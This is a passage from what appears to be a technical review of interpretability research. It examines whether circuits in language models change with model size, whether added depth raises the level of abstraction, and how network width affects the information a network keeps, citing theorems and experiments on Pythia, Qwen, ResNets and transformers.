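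| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

However, the counts for the two families use different units. Ablating a shared key-value head in Qwen disables all six or seven heads that use it, so for IOI, one ablation in Qwen removes more heads than the two to five ablations in Pythia.

Much of the difference in induction may also come from the unit of ablation. If Qwen's ablations all hit different groups, they disabled 14, 36 and 42 heads in the three models, or 4, 11 and 5 per cent of the total. The 22 and 28 ablations in the larger Pythia models disabled 6 and 3 per cent of the heads. If several of Qwen's ablations hit the same group, they disabled fewer heads, and its circuits are more concentrated than these percentages indicate.

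The gap in factual recall is too large for the unit to explain, but the decisive heads in the 1.5B and 7B Qwen models are in layer 0, the first layer. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) found that models are extremely sensitive to ablation of the first layer. Ablating that layer gives all later layers unfamiliar input, so a model could fail at factual recall because it can no longer process text properly.

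*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) uses loss on general text to distinguish ablations that impair a specific task from those that damage the whole model. In one transformer, zeroing four first-layer heads reduced accuracy on a task from 84 to 15 per cent but raised loss on general text only from 1.71 to 1.82. Zeroing all 16 first-layer heads reduced accuracy to a similar 13 per cent but raised general loss to 3.96, which showed damage to the whole model that task accuracy alone did not reveal.

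As a control for IOI, Venkatesh ablated a random head from the middle of the network, which did no harm. This shows that not every ablation is damaging, but not that the layer-0 heads are specific to the task. In both the 1.5B and the 7B model, the top head for IOI and the top head for factual recall belong to the same key-value group, although the tasks have little in common, which suggests that the layer-0 heads are not task-specific. Measuring the loss on ordinary text after ablating that group would be a better control.

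Venkatesh also reports that factual recall suddenly comes to depend on a single bottleneck somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The evidence for the smaller model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, is inconsistent, because the results table and one passage give the number of ablations needed to disable recall as one, while another passage gives it as eight. If the number is one, the decisive head moves from layer 4 to layer 0 as size increases, but the circuit becomes no more concentrated. Eight seems more plausible, because removing every head in layers 0 and 4 still left the smaller model with 12.7 per cent accuracy, down from about 54 per cent.

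The two families also differ in training, and Pythia computes each layer's attention and MLP in parallel instead of one after the other. Even a real difference between their circuits would therefore not show that shared keys and values cause it. Venkatesh says that a proper test would need matched models trained with and without sharing. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found differences in circuits between architectures even among models of about 1 billion parameters, so a test of size has to stay within one family.

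Ablation counts can also be misleading within a model family. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. A high count may therefore reflect many backup components rather than a large circuit.

### How much circuits vary within one model

A difference between circuits from models of two sizes means little unless it exceeds the differences between circuits found in a single model. Makou and colleagues measured this variation within each model by repeating their search three times with fresh words of similar frequency. The Jaccard similarity between the resulting circuits' edges averaged 0.80 in Pythia 70M, 0.59 in 160M, 0.45 in 410M, 0.48 in 1B and 0.39 in 1.4B. Two circuits of equal size with a similarity of 0.39 share only a little over half their edges.

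The circuits nevertheless performed the same function. In every model above 70M parameters, the edges found under most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the full circuits' performance. Edges that appeared only with words of a certain frequency improved accuracy on other words by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on words of that frequency. To check that their tests could detect a difference, the team trained small transformers to use two different rules, and the tests distinguished the circuits for each rule.

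Faithfulness scores also depend on the test used. When Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing edge of the selected components instead of only the selected edges, accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies corrupt the rest of the model in the same way.

Changing the form of a task can substantially change what a circuit explains. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, such as IOI sentences with three people instead of two, and found a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They tested whether each circuit was nearly as faithful on another variant as that variant's own circuit.

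| Task | Pairs tested | Both circuits transfer | One transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Finding which object is in a named box | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Circuits for repeated sequences, the standard test of induction, transferred every time. IOI circuits transferred in both directions in only 3 of 21 pairs, even though the model was the same. So when two studies find different IOI circuits in a small and a large model, the difference may come from the sentences they used rather than from model size.

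A faithful circuit can also combine several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about boxes and searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. If a larger model used two mechanisms for a task where a smaller one used one, a researcher who found a single faithful circuit in each could miss the difference.

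Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that a circuit's components can depend more on the search method than on the task. In five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, circuits that two different methods found for the same task had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.23. Circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56, largely because they shared many MLPs. Removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits in a small and a large model may therefore be similar only because both include general-purpose components. This objection applies less to the step scores of Tigges and colleagues, because those depend on what particular heads do.

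Venkatesh's ablation counts for factual recall vary too much with the set of facts tested to show an effect of model size. On the facts that all three Pythia models knew, the counts from the smallest model to the largest (6.9B) were 135, 50 and 93, with no clear trend. On the full set of facts that each model knew, they were 135, 36 and 4, which would suggest that circuits become much more concentrated with size.

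The three-step account of IOI has better support, because heads with the same roles appeared at several model sizes, and as a group they kept those roles while individual heads changed. The absence of duplicate-token heads in Pythia 160M is harder to interpret, since it could be due to the model's size, its seed or the 70 sentences used in the search. Van der Wal and colleagues trained this model repeatedly with different seeds, so researchers could test these explanations by repeating the search in each run with several kinds of sentence.

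## Does depth set the level of abstraction?

Lu and colleagues suggested that depth may determine the level of abstraction, but they did not define abstraction, and the answer depends on the definition. An earlier survey, *Representation Learning* (2012), argues that deep networks can potentially develop more abstract features in higher layers because they can build abstract concepts out of less abstract ones. It adds that abstract concepts are usually unaffected by small changes in the input. Researchers can test at least three versions of the idea.

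| Abstraction as | A concept is more abstract if |
|---|---|
| Composed steps | Computing it takes more operations, each using the result of the one before |
| Linear readout | A linear probe can recover it more accurately from a layer's activations |
| Abstraction score | Its direction in activation space stays the same in different contexts |

These properties need not go together. Suppose a layer has four units, one each for red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. A linear probe can read the shape perfectly by adding the two square units and subtracting the two circle units. But changing a square to a circle affects only the two red units if the shape is red, and only the two blue units if it is blue, so the two directions of change are perpendicular and the abstraction score is zero. A probe trained only on red shapes would do no better than chance on blue ones.

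Later layers could be more abstract than earlier ones in every network, even if a 24-layer network ended up no more abstract than a 12-layer one. A test of whether network size affects abstraction therefore has to compare whole networks, not just layers within one network.

### Functions that need many layers

Some functions are cheap to compute with many layers and extremely expensive with few. Telgarsky's example, from *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016), starts with a triangle:

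*m*(*x*) = 2*x* for *x* from 0 to ½, and 2 − 2*x* for *x* from ½ to 1

Two ReLU units can compute a function whose graph is a single triangle. Applying the function twice gives two triangles, three times gives four, and *k* times gives a graph with 2ᵏ straight pieces. A deep network can do this with two units per application, so ten applications take 20 units and produce 1,024 pieces. A network with one hidden layer and a single input can have at most one more straight piece than it has units, so it needs 1,023 units to produce as many.

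The general theorem also covers approximation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that for every sufficiently large *L*, a network with on the order of *L*² layers and *L*² units can compute some function exactly, while every ReLU network with at most *L* layers and 2ᴸ units has an average error of at least 1/32 on that function. At *L* = 20, 2ᴸ is more than a million. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the result also holds for many other activation functions.

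Eldan and Shamir proved that adding one layer can greatly reduce the number of units a network needs. Their example uses functions that depend only on a point's distance from the origin. A network with two hidden layers can add up the squared coordinates in the first and apply a function to the total in the second. With one hidden layer, the number of units required for their example grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

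However, a network that can represent a function may still fail to learn it. According to *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021), standard training algorithms cannot learn Telgarsky's function, even in networks deep enough to represent it. Depth-separation theorems limit what a shallow network of moderate size can compute, but they do not predict what the extra layers of a deep network will learn.

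### Why induction needs a second layer

A similar theorem covers induction, the copying mechanism found in many language models. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) gives the example string *baebcabebdea*. The *a* before the final one is followed by *b*, so the correct output for the final *a* is *b*.

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that one layer is not enough for this task unless the transformer is very large. Size here means the number of heads, the length of the vectors and the number of bits used to store each value. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) restates the result as a requirement that the size of a one-layer transformer grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, the number of heads and the vector length can stay constant, and the number of bits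 only has to grow with the logarithm of the text's length. Going from a thousand tokens to a million therefore doubles the number of bits that two layers need, but multiplies the minimum size for one layer by a thousand.

The proof uses communication complexity, the study of how many bits two people must exchange to answer a question. Suppose Alice has a list of *n* bits, and Bob knows the position of the one they need. If only Alice can send a message, her message must be about *n* bits long, because she does not know which bit they need.

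This becomes an induction task if Alice's bits are half of the tokens in a text and Bob fills in the other half, placing a copy of the text's final token just before the bit he needs. In a one-layer transformer, the final token attends to the others before any of them contains information about its neighbours. Alice could therefore add up everything the final token would receive from her half and send Bob only the totals. The length of this message is roughly the number of heads times the vector length times the number of bits per value. If that product is much smaller than *n*, the message cannot always contain the answer, so the transformer must fail on some texts. A second layer removes this limit, because the first layer can add information about the previous token to each token.

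Sanford and colleagues also cite experiments in which two-layer transformers learned the task but one-layer transformers were difficult to train on it. The induction circuit should therefore disappear when a size check goes from two layers to one. Going from 12 layers to 24 does not cross this threshold.

But the number of layers does not have to match the number of steps. In the 2-hop version of the task, the model takes the *b* it has just found and looks up the previous *b*, which came just before a *c*, so the answer is *c*. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* shows that the depth required grows only with the logarithm of the number of hops. If every token already has a link that goes back two hops, one more layer can follow two such links and reach back four.

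### An exact law for the abstraction score

In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham derive a formula for how depth affects the abstraction score α. They consider objects with two properties, shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue), and average a layer's activations over each of the four classes. To compute α, they subtract the red-circle average from the red-square average, do the same for blue, and take the cosine similarity of the two differences. The score is 1 if the direction from circle to square is the same for both colours, 0 if the two directions are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

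The score affects how well probes generalise. If a researcher trains a shape probe on red objects, its error on blue objects is approximately

Φ(−α*d*/2σ)

where *d* is the distance between the averages for blue squares and blue circles, σ is the spread of the blue examples along the probe's direction, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When *d* is four times σ, the error is 2 per cent for α = 1, 16 per cent for α = 0.5 and 50 per cent for α = 0.

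An interaction between shape and colour lowers the score. This is a component of the activations that separates red squares and blue circles from blue squares and red circles. If ν is the variance of this component divided by that of the shape component, then

α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν)

The raw inputs have a score of their own, and so do the targets, the outputs that the network learns to produce. For a linear network with *L* hidden layers, the score of the last hidden layer at the end of training is given by

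arctanh α_final = arctanh α_input/(*L* + 1) + *L* arctanh α_target/(*L* + 1)

The arctanh function appears because arctanh α = −½ ln ν, and each layer multiplies ν by the same factor. With an input score of 0.2, a target score of 0.9 and three hidden layers, arctanh α = 0.203/4 + 3 × 1.472/4 ≈ 1.155, so the score is tanh(1.155) ≈ 0.82.

| Hidden layers | Final score (input 0.2, target 0.9) | Final score (input 0.9, target 0.2) |
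|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| 9 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| 19 | 0.89 | 0.26 |

Adding layers thus moves the last hidden layer closer to the targets. This raises the score only if the targets are more abstract than the inputs, and each extra layer adds less than the one before.

The formula assumes that the layers stay balanced during training, meaning that all layers amplify the shape component by the same factor and the interaction component by a second shared factor. On the arctanh scale, the network then goes from inputs to targets in *L* + 1 equal steps, and layer *ℓ* is *ℓ*/(*L* + 1) of the way there. In the first example, the middle hidden layer has a score of 0.68 whether the network has 1, 3 or 9 hidden layers. A deeper network takes smaller steps along the same path, so its last hidden layer is closer to the targets.

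In this model, relative depth determines how abstract a layer is, which fits the stretching that Csordás and colleagues observed between Qwen 2.5 models. Extra layers also raise the abstraction score without letting the network compute anything new, because a linear network computes a linear function however many layers it has. A higher score is therefore not evidence that a network composes more steps.

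Besides balanced layers, the formula assumes that the output weights are always optimal for the current activations and that the data is symmetric between the two values of each property. It gives the score at the end of training, but the score can be higher earlier. For networks with one hidden layer, Yang and colleagues prove that smaller initial weights produce a higher peak. With very small initial weights, the score comes close to 1 and stays there for a long time, even if its final value is much lower. A comparison across depths could therefore be misleading if the initial weights differ in scale or if training stops early.

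### Tests in nonlinear networks

The depth law is unproven for non-linear networks. For very wide networks, Yang and colleagues prove that applying ReLU or a smooth S-shaped function to a layer's values cannot raise a positive score and generally lowers it. ReLU also makes the score depend more on the inputs. With one hidden layer and perfectly abstract targets, a linear network always reaches a score of 1, but a ReLU network does so only if the inputs' score is at least zero.

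Yang and colleagues tested the effect of ReLU-like functions in Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model, by making the fully connected network in its last block linear. They measured directions between languages, such as the difference between "man" and "hombre", using 80 word pairs for each of 18 translation directions. The average score rose from 0.207 to 0.242, and the average accuracy of probes on new word pairs rose from 94.4 to 95.3 per cent. The score therefore depends partly on whether a researcher measures it before or after the non-linear function, so a size check should measure it at the same point in every network.

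They tested the effect of depth by training ResNets with 2, 4, 6 and 8 residual blocks on pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres. Every network had 32 channels, with 20 seeds at each depth. The last block's score rose with the number of blocks, and within the 8-block networks the score rose from block to block, as the linear theory predicts.

This is a well-controlled size check, since only depth varied. It supports the direction of the effect but not the exact formula. All the networks trained for 50 epochs, so if the score passes through a peak in ResNets too, networks of different depth may have been at different stages when training stopped.

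Other evidence in the paper comes from comparing layers within one system. The score rose through the layers of DINOv3, an image transformer, and was higher in a later region of the macaque visual system than in an earlier one. These results fit the claim that later layers are more abstract, but they cannot show what happens when a network gets more layers.

### The breadth of the training data

Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute abstraction*, argue that depth alone does not produce truly abstract representations, and that the variety of the training data is crucial. They call this variety breadth, to distinguish it from a layer's width. In their example, a description of Earth's animals has to be revised to cover animals from many planets. If it cannot get longer, it has to drop details such as the difference between whales and dolphins to make room for broader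 distinctions.

They define abstraction by how little a representation depends on the particular data. A representation in their theory is a probability distribution over on–off features, ordered from the broadest to the most detailed. Each time the data broadens, three things happen:

1. A new broadest feature appears, which is on for half of the cases.
2. The state with every feature off becomes more likely, by just enough to keep the total information constant.
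3. The most detailed feature disappears.

They prove that, for a given amount of information, repeating these steps leads to the same distribution from any starting point. In this distribution, a state's probability depends only on its most detailed active feature. They take this as the ideal abstract representation because nothing in it depends on what the data was about.

In their experiments with deep belief networks and autoencoders, which learn without labels, representations came closer to this ideal in deeper layers and with broader data. This is a fourth meaning of abstraction, and it may not agree with the abstraction score. But both theories imply that training affects how abstract a network's layers become, which is another reason to keep the data and targets the same across depths.

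### Layers that add little to linear readout

In image classifiers, linear probes often stop improving well before the last layer, as they do inside the block structure of large ResNets. If depth set abstraction in the sense of linear readout, they should keep improving through to the last layer. Masarczyk and colleagues call the layers up to the point where probes stop improving the extractor and the rest the tunnel, and they place the boundary where probes reach 95 per cent of the network's final accuracy. In their fully connected networks, adding layers lengthened only the tunnel. The table gives the boundary layer for convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10.

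| Network | Quarter width | Standard width | Double width |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet-18 | 15 | 13 | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 24 | 20 | 24 |

The extra layers of VGG-19 did not change the boundary. The classes became readable after more layers in ResNet-34 than in ResNet-18, but there is no sign that the additional layers were necessary, since ResNet-18 made the classes readable with fewer.

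The boundary's position also depends on the task. In ResNet-34 it was at layer 20 for CIFAR-10, at layer 29 for CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, and at layer 17 for CINIC-10, a larger dataset with ten classes. Masarczyk and colleagues conclude that the number of classes, not the number of training images, determines the tunnel's length. VGG-19 fits this conclusion better than ResNet-34 does, because its boundary was at the same layer for both ten-class datasets.

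Tunnel layers bring the representations of same-class images closer together and move the classes apart. In the fully connected and VGG networks, the activations also end up varying in only about as many directions as there are classes. These changes make the layers more abstract by the 2012 survey's standard of ignoring small changes. But the tunnel also discards information about other concepts. When Masarczyk and colleagues used networks trained on CIFAR-10 to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100, probes usually did best at the last layer before the tunnel.

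A shorter VGG trained from scratch did about as well as the full network, provided it was at least as long as the extractor. However, resetting the tunnel's weights to their initial values in a trained network greatly reduced accuracy. A network can therefore do without the tunnel if it is trained without one, but a network trained with a tunnel comes to depend on it.

### How language models use depth

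Csordás and colleagues found a comparable division in language models, mainly in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's output step to an intermediate layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. These predictions began to approach the final one from about the middle of the network. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on how the model processed later tokens, but it affected the current prediction as much as skipping an earlier layer did. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction instead of computing intermediate results for later use. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in models trained on protein sequences.

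If models used depth to compose steps, they should use later layers more on harder problems. Csordás and colleagues found no such shift on questions with more reasoning steps or on harder mathematics problems, using 20 examples for each level of difficulty. But transformers they trained from scratch on mathematics did use more layers for later steps, especially when trained to predict the answer but not the question. The pattern in general language models may therefore come from what they learn to predict rather than from a limit of the transformer design.

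Hu and colleagues measured how far through Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes the change to refinement happens. They defined the turning point in three ways: where layers switch from erasing what is in the residual stream to strengthening it, where the difference between the logit lens's prediction and the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and where the lens's five most likely tokens start to overlap with the final five. The table gives relative depths for the instruction-tuned models on HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding.

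| Parameters | Layers | Switch to strengthening | Half the maximum difference | Overlap in likeliest tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models use a stable share of their layers, and that neither harder tasks nor extra training in reasoning increases it. The stability is clearest for the switch to strengthening. But the size of the share depends on how it is defined. The 32-billion-parameter model has 20 layers left after the turning point by one measure and 3 by another. They acknowledge that the measures are somewhat unstable. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the second measure put the turning point at a relative depth of 0.75 on HellaSwag and 0.07 on school mathematics.

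In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that models use more layers for harder problems. They gave models family stories in which the answer, such as "grandson", follows from a chain of 2 to 10 relationships. The answer is always a single token, so the model has to find it in one pass through its layers. In some of the larger models, including the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the correct answer began to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but they also did badly on the task, so they may not have been composing the relationships.

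Curth and colleagues also replaced activations at single tokens and found that models generally used more layers to combine information across tokens for longer chains. The effect was clearer after they fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task, and strongest when the fine-tuning did not preserve general language ability. Their results differ from those of the two earlier studies partly because those studies averaged over all the tokens of longer answers, which could hide an effect at the few tokens where the reasoning happens.

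The residual stream can also make layers look redundant when they are not. Suppose that each layer adds a vector of the same length to the residual stream, perpendicular to everything added before. The stream after 30 layers and the stream after 31 then have a cosine similarity of √(30/31) ≈ 0.98, even though the new layer contributed something entirely new. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, turn this into a baseline. They use CKA between all pairs of layers to estimate how many distinct states a model passes through, and show that perpendicular additions give

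2*L*/(*L* + 1)

for a model with *L* layers. This is less than 2 at any depth, so a result such as "1.5 distinct states in 32 layers" does not mean that 30 layers are idle.

Fifteen of the 16 language models they tested were 20 to 44 per cent below this baseline, mainly because different layers add similar vectors. So real models have some redundancy beyond what adding up the layers' outputs produces. The skipping experiments of Csordás and colleagues avoid this problem because they do not depend on similarity.

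A model can still need its later layers even if their role is refinement. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) reports that cutting a 28-layer Qwen 2.5 mathematics model to its first 14 layers raised its perplexity above 10,000, making it about as uncertain as if it were choosing at random among 10,000 tokens. Csordás and colleagues also found that depth predicted benchmark performance across 132 language models, even after controlling for other aspects of scale.

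### The claim that stands

The evidence supports the claim that a network of practical size needs a minimum number of layers to perform some computations. For example, a one-layer transformer of practical size cannot perform induction. Above that minimum, extra layers may add composed steps, move the last layers closer to the targets, or only refine an answer that can already be read from earlier layers. Which of these happens depends on the task and the training data, so depth alone does not set the level of abstraction.

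A researcher who finds a concept halfway through a 12-layer language model should therefore start by predicting that it will appear about halfway through a 24-layer one, rather than that the deeper model will have a more abstract version. The best tasks for testing whether added depth produces new abstraction have a known minimum depth, such as induction with several hops. Training networks just above and just below that minimum, and measuring the abstraction score and probe accuracy in each, would show whether the three kinds of abstraction increase together.

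## Does width set the loss of information?

Lu and colleagues also conjecture that width may influence how much information about the input a network loses across its layers. Their theorems support a limited version of this, for networks whose layers have about as many units as the input has values, or fewer. A wider network can keep all the information in its input, and width then affects how easily a probe or a later layer can read it.

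### What Lu and colleagues proved

Let *n* be the number of values in the input, such as 784 for a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels. The theorems concern fully connected ReLU networks with one output and any number of layers. Error is the total absolute difference between the network's output and a target function over all possible inputs. The target function must be integrable, meaning that its total absolute value over those inputs is finite.

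A network with *n* inputs and width *n* + 4 can approximate any integrable function as closely as desired. The proof builds the network from blocks, each of which handles one small cube of the input space. In every layer, *n* units carry the input forward, two store the sum of what earlier blocks computed, and the last two work on the current cube. This construction makes the network very deep, because each block has 4*n* + 1 layers and there can be many cubes. For example, dividing the range of each of ten inputs into ten intervals gives ten billion cubes.

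With width *n* or less, the network's error on almost every integrable function is either infinite or no lower than that of a network that always outputs zero. This happens because distinct inputs produce the same activations in some layer. Each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so no later layer can separate those inputs.

If the first layer has only *n* − 1 units, the input can always move in some direction without changing any weighted sum. With *n* units the sums can all be independent, but ReLU still merges inputs. Once a unit outputs zero, the input can move in the direction that lowers only that unit's sum without changing any activation, so the network's output is constant along an infinite ray. Such rays start from most inputs, so if the constant is not zero, the total error is infinite.

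The failure at width *n* depends on inputs that can be arbitrarily large. Kim, Min and Park (2023) proved in *Minimum width for universal approximation using ReLU networks on compact domain* that when every input value lies between 0 and 1, the minimum width for *n* inputs and *m* outputs is exactly the largest of *n*, *m* and 2. With one output and at least two inputs, width *n* is therefore enough and width *n* − 1 is not. Their network encodes the whole input as a single number and then decodes that number into the output, so the number of values in a layer does not by itself limit how much information they can carry.

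The minimum width is higher if the error has to be small at every input instead of on average. For one output, it is *n* + 1. For several outputs, Chu and Weinkove (2026) proved in *The Minimal Width of Neural Networks and Immersions of Real Projective Space* that it is *n* + *m* when *n* is 2, 3, 4, 7 or 8 and *m* is at most *n*. It is still unknown for most other combinations of *n* and *m*.

Their argument, which extends one by Hwang, shows that a narrow network can fail at a task even when it keeps all its inputs distinct. With two inputs and two outputs, the target function moves each point on a circle to twice its angle, so the circle's image goes round twice. If a network of width 3 could approximate this function, a slightly altered version of the network would keep all inputs distinct in its hidden layers. That would produce a closed loop winding twice around a cylinder without crossing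 itself, which is impossible. A fourth unit gives the loop room to pass over itself.

### Replacing width with depth

Lu and colleagues also asked how much deeper a narrow network must be to match a wide one. For every whole number *k* ≥ *n* + 4, they found a network of width 2*k*² and depth 3 that is hard for narrower networks to match. If the narrower networks' weights are kept within any fixed limit, none of width *k*^1.5 and depth *k* + 2 can match it beyond a certain accuracy. For *k* = 100, the wide network has 20,000 units per layer, and the narrow networks that can't match it have 1,000 units per layer and 102 layers.

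This shows that narrowing a network can require a polynomial increase in depth, whereas removing layers can require an exponential increase in width. The failing networks also have only about *k*⁴ weights, while the wide one has up to 4*k*⁴, so the theorem does not show that narrow networks use their weights less efficiently. In experiments, slightly larger narrow networks approximated wide ones fairly well. Networks with 7 layers of 34 units approximated random networks with 3 layers of 50 units with a mean squared error that averaged 0.008 and was 0.030 in the worst of 50 runs. Lu and colleagues left open whether some wide networks need an exponentially deeper replacement.

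*Width is Less Important than Depth in ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proved that a ReLU network of width 5*n* or 10, whichever is larger, can approximate any wider ReLU network with *n* inputs. With ten inputs, 50 units per layer are enough to approximate a network with 20,000 per layer. If the wide network has width *N* and depth *L*, it has about *N*²*L* weights, and the narrow one needs about *L* times as many, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. The approximation holds for all but a small fraction of inputs from a bounded region.

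The narrow network packs the outputs of a whole layer into one number. If two units output 0.123 and 0.456, it can store them as 0.123456. It then simulates the next layer one unit at a time, whereas the wide network computes the units in parallel. For each unit, it extracts the digits of each packed value, multiplies the value by the right weight, adds up the results and appends the total to a new packed number. It extracts binary digits with Telgarsky's repeated triangle function. Another version of the construction needs a width of only *n* + 2, but increases the number of weights by a further factor of *n*.

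These proofs assume exact arithmetic. Packing the values of 1,000 units into one number, at ten bits each, takes 10,000 bits, while training usually uses 16 or 32 bits per value. Vardi and colleagues proved what narrow networks can compute in principle, but a trained network of width 50 could not pack values this way on a large scale.

### When a ReLU layer loses nothing

A two-dimensional example shows how ReLU loses information and how extra width can prevent it. If a layer has two units that output ReLU(*x*₁) and ReLU(*x*₂), the inputs (−1, −2) and (−3, −5) both become (0, 0), and later layers cannot distinguish them. If the layer also has two units that output ReLU(−*x*₁) and ReLU(−*x*₂), the same inputs become (0, 0, 1, 2) and (0, 0, 3, 5). Subtracting the last two values from the first two then recovers the original input, and this works for any input.

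A layer is injective if it maps distinct inputs to distinct outputs. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2020) proved that a ReLU layer with *n* inputs needs at least 2*n* units to be injective, and that 2*n* are enough if the weights are chosen as in the example. Only active units, those with a positive output, carry information about small changes in the input, so recovering *n* values takes at least *n* active units. A unit without a bias that is active for an input *x* is inactive for −*x*, so *x* and −*x* need separate sets of *n* units, or 2*n* in total.

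| Type of layer | Units needed for *n* inputs |
|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU (shrinks negative values instead of removing them) | *n* |
| ReLU, specially chosen weights | 2*n* |
| ReLU, random weights from a bell curve | Between 4*n* and 7*n*, probably about 6.7*n* |

The last row comes from *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer* (Xie, 2026). About half of a random layer's units are active for a typical input, so 2*n* units would be just enough on average. But the condition has to hold for every input, including the one that activates the fewest units. As layers get larger, the chance that a random layer is injective goes to zero below a sharp threshold and to one above it. Xie proved that the threshold is between 4 and 7 units per input value, and numerical calculations put it near 6.698. For 512 input values, that is about 3,430 units.

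Most networks widen far less than this from layer to layer, so many of their ReLU layers are not injective over all possible inputs. These layers may still keep the inputs they actually receive distinct. A layer directly after another ReLU layer receives no negative values, and on such inputs even the original two-unit layer loses no information. Puthawala and colleagues showed that roughly doubling the dimension once, from input to output, can be enough to make a whole network injective. In *Deep ReLU networks*, Stojnic (2024) likewise calculated that the expansion each layer needs falls rapidly with depth.

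### The problem with mutual information

Mutual information seems the obvious way to measure what a layer keeps. For an input *X* and a layer's activations *T*, it is

*I*(*X*; *T*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *X*)

where *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the activations, in bits, and *H*(*T* | *X*) is the uncertainty that remains when the input is known. Once training is over, most networks always produce the same activations for the same input, so the second term is zero. The first term reaches its maximum whenever every input in the dataset produces different activations, even if the differences are tiny. To get a finite and more informative number, researchers usually round activations into bins, but then the result depends on the size of the bins.

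Li and Liu (2019) ran into this problem when they varied width in *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks*. Each network had six convolutional layers, with the same number of channels (1, 3, 6 or 12) in every layer, and was trained on 10,000 images of handwritten digits or clothing. A layer can reveal at most log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits about which of the 10,000 images it received. Every convolutional layer reached this limit at every width, even with a single channel.

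Li and Liu explain that the images are all different, and so are their activations. One channel contains hundreds of values, and two images almost never fall into the same bins on all of them. But numbering the images from 1 to 10,000 would give the same score, although no linear probe could recognise a digit or a shoe from those numbers. Only the output layer's score rose with width, and Li and Liu conclude from this that wide networks capture more information. However, the output layer's information about the labels also rises as the network classifies more images correctly, so the increase may only reflect higher accuracy.

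### Language models keep the whole prompt

For language models, the literal claim that a narrow network loses information about its input is almost always false. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a transformer of the usual kind gives every prompt, up to any fixed length, a different vector at its last token. This holds "almost surely", meaning with probability one over the random initial weights, and it remains true after any finite number of gradient descent steps. The proof has four steps:

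1. If all the model's components are smooth, as with the common GELU function but not with ReLU, the squared distance between two prompts' vectors is an analytic function of the weights, one that a power series describes around every point.
2. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so thin that random weights have no chance of landing on it.
3. For any two prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that give them different vectors, which rules out the first possibility.
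4. A gradient step can stretch or bend the distribution of possible weights, but it cannot squeeze the distribution onto such a thin set.

Only the third step depends on width. The construction uses three perpendicular directions, each also perpendicular to the direction that the model's normalisation removes. A width of 4 and one attention head per layer are therefore enough.

The team also searched for collisions in trained models. Among 100,000 prompts, which form about five billion pairs, no two produced the same vector in any layer of any model tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last, both far above the collision threshold of 0.000001.

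Nikolaou and colleagues then recovered prompts from a layer's vectors in GPT-2 small. Their algorithm tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first vector, then keeps that token and moves on to the second. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in an average of 28 seconds each. The algorithm needs the vector at every position, though. The last token's vector alone identifies the prompt in theory, but they do not show how to recover the prompt from it efficiently.

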